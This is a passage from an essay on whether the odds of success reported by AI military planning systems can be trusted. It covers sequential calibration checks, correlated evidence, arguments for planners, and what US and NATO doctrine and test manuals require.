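to the evidence for overconfidence. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to $\ln 20 = 3.00$, so it takes about $3.00/0.311 \approx 10$ milestones. If the planner is calibrated, each milestone adds on average $0.9\ln 1.5 - 0.1\ln 4 = 0.226$ to the evidence for calibration, and 20 to 1 takes about 13. (The true averages are nearer 12 and 14, because the ratio usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.)

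The commander can look at the ratio after every milestone. If the planner is calibrated, each milestone multiplies $R$ by 4 one time in ten and by 2/3 the other nine times, so the multiplier averages exactly 1. Statisticians call a measure of evidence with this property an e-value. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses e-values to check forecasts as their results come in, and notes that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. The ratio therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 against a calibrated planner, however long the operation lasts.

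The check works well only for detecting gross overconfidence. If the rival hypothesis were 80% instead of 60%, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 70 milestones if the planner is overconfident and 80 if it is calibrated. If milestones rated at 90% actually succeed 80% of the time, the results fit 90% slightly better than 60%, so a long run of them would tend to favour "calibrated" even though the planner is overconfident.

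Correlated milestones provide less evidence than independent ones because their outcomes partly repeat each other. Suppose all ten milestones depend on whether the enemy has a reserve nearby, and all ten fail because it does. The formula for independent milestones would give more than a million to one for overconfidence, but the correct ratio is 4 to 1, because the commander has learned only that the reserve was there. Even with a calibrated planner, all ten would fail in one such operation out of ten.

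If every pair of milestones has a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ milestones give about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, 19 milestones match ten independent ones. At 0.3, ten milestones match 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above about 3.3. At that correlation, more milestones from the same operation hardly help, and the commander needs results from other operations or exercises.

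The planner could also update its odds before each milestone, using the earlier results. If the updated odds are right, the one-in-20 limit on false alarms holds even when the milestones are correlated. But this tests the updated odds rather than the odds the commander relied on when deciding to attack.

In either case, the staff must fix each forecast, and what counts as a hit, before they know the result. The record of six hits and four misses favours overconfidence by 22 to 1, but if the staff later decide that two of the misses were late successes, it becomes eight hits and two misses, which favours calibration by 1.6 to 1. Choosing which milestones to count after the fact can bias the record in the same way. The commander should also fix the rival hypothesis in advance, because a figure chosen to match the results will always seem better supported than it is.

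Even a careful check may come too late, since a commander ten milestones into an attack may be unable to withdraw. Good early results also don't rule out a trap. In the cyclic attack on KataGo, milestones based on the state of the board would have looked fine for most of the game.

### Replies to the argument

Supporters of planners have four good replies. Each holds for some of a commander's decisions, but none is enough to justify launching an attack based only on the planner's odds.

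A commander who has already decided to attack only needs to know which plan is best, and a planning system can rank plans correctly even when its odds are wrong. A correct ranking is a realistic hope when two plans use the same troops and ground and rest on the same assumptions about the enemy, because most errors then affect both equally.

Planning systems can also help without stating any odds. In the staff-college exercise that Small Wars Journal describes, the language model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base before the officers planning supplies noticed it. A commander can check a fuel shortage directly. The groups that used the model also reportedly identified 40% more risks and branches of the plan than the groups working by hand, though the article doesn't explain how anyone counted these.

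The reply is weaker when one plan is more familiar than the other. Suppose the planner rates a conventional attack at 80% and an unusual one at 90%, but their true chances of success are 80% and 50%. The planner then ranks the worse plan first. The reply fails altogether when the question is whether to attack. If the planner rates two flank attacks at 90% and 85% but their true chances are 70% and 65%, neither is worthwhile at the stakes used earlier, even though the planner ranks them correctly. Waiting is also hard to include in the ranking, because its value depends on things a battle simulator may not cover, such as diplomacy or reinforcements.

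Longer searches corrected many of KataGo's mistakes, and a longer search by a military planning system might likewise show that a promising advance leads into an ambush. The longer search helps a commander choose between two routes if the simulator correctly represents the terrain, the units and the enemy's possible replies.

But a longer search cannot reveal an enemy reserve that the simulator leaves out, and comparing more plans may even make the overstatement worse. For a commander deciding whether to attack, a longer search is therefore useful mainly as a warning. The commander should distrust the odds if they fall sharply as the search gets longer, but the simulator may be wrong even if they stay at 90%.

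Human staffs are overconfident too. A commander who ignores the planner still has to rely on somebody's judgement, and officers also work with wrong assumptions and too few wars to learn from. It would be a mistake to reject the planner for a fault that officers share. The fair test is to have both the staff and the planner state odds for the same exercises and score them on the results.

This is a good argument for using a planner alongside a staff, particularly to compare plans, but it doesn't show that the planner's odds are accurate enough to act on. Suppose that plans the planner rates at 90% succeed 70% of the time, and plans the staff rates at 90% succeed 60% of the time. The planner's estimates are more accurate, but if an attack is only worth launching with an 80% chance of success, a 90% rating from the planner still doesn't justify it.

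If every headquarters uses the same planning software, they will all make the same mistake, which is less likely with separate human staffs. An enemy who discovers the mistake can exploit it repeatedly. Human review may not catch it, since the officers in the staff-college exercise took only 60 to 90 seconds to check each result.

*Exercises can correct the odds.* This is the most promising reply, because it works even if nobody knows why the odds are wrong. Suppose a planner gives each of 60 plans a 90% chance of success. Each plan is then tested in a separate exercise against officers who are free to fight as they like, and 42 succeed. The corrected figure is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 80%. For operations that closely resemble the exercises, the commander can use this figure to compare plans and to decide whether to go ahead.

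Exercises could also replace some of the guesswork in the discount. If organisers ran some of them with unusual enemy tactics or missing equipment, the results would give an estimate of how often plans rated at 90% succeed in unfamiliar situations, but not of how likely the next war is to be unfamiliar.

Correcting the stated odds with results from exercises does not make them reliable for a first attack on a new enemy. The officers who play the enemy come from the commander's own side and probably think in similar ways. The correction reflects success against those officers, and applying it to a real enemy assumes that the enemy will fight as they do, which was already in doubt. A new version of the planner would also need new exercises, just as Stockfish needs a new conversion from evaluations to win probabilities when its evaluation network changes.

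### What doctrine and test guidance ask for

According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, an undated summary of US joint planning doctrine, senior commanders should develop courses of action that identify costs, risks and the "probability of success or failure". This probability is the chance that the military objectives will contribute to national strategic aims. A planning system's estimate of a 90% chance of capturing a bridge is narrower, because the capture may do little to win the war.

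Under the same doctrine, commanders should keep measuring progress during an operation. Staffs already do this work, so the milestone check would only require them to write down the odds first.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) leaves the choice of plan to the commander, who decides using the staff's recommendations and their own experience and judgement. The commander can accept a plan, change it, merge it with another or order a new one, and should explain which risks they are accepting. A commander who follows this doctrine could record how far they discounted the planner's odds, for example by noting that the planner estimated a 90% chance of success and that they assumed 70%.

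Test policy gives less guidance on whether stated odds are right. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, in which testers judge whether a system works under realistic conditions. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This exclusion covers self-play, as in AlphaZero, and language models like the one at the staff college.

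For the systems it does cover, the manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures of a model, but not calibration. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Precision is the share of predicted successes that really succeed, and recall is the share of real successes that the model predicted. None of these depends on how confident the model was, so testers could follow the manual exactly and still miss severe overconfidence. If a planner predicts success for 100 plans and 70 succeed, its accuracy is 70% whether it gave each plan a 70% or a 99% chance.

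Other rules in the manual would help with unfamiliar situations. Testers must keep test data that the developers never see, and it must include examples unlike the training data. The Department of Defense also wants testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what a system does outside the conditions it was designed for. A planner that warned its users about unfamiliar situations would do better on this test than one that kept reporting 90%.

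The Department of Defense does discuss reinforcement learning in its guidebook for developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still under development. It calls the reward function the "natural metric" for a model's performance, reasoning that any better metric would also make a better reward. Reward is a sensible measure of how well a system acts, but a planner can act well and still give inaccurate odds. The department also says that, when the guidebook was written, the armed services had published no procedures or standards for validating machine-learning models.

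An article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine comes closer to what a commander needs by recommending that future defence AI systems report a confidence value with each result, calibrated so that users can interpret it the same way across systems. This is only a proposal, but the Department of Defense already lets test teams add measures suited to a particular mission. A team testing a planner that the manual covers could therefore record the planner's odds before each trial and report a Brier score without waiting for a new policy.
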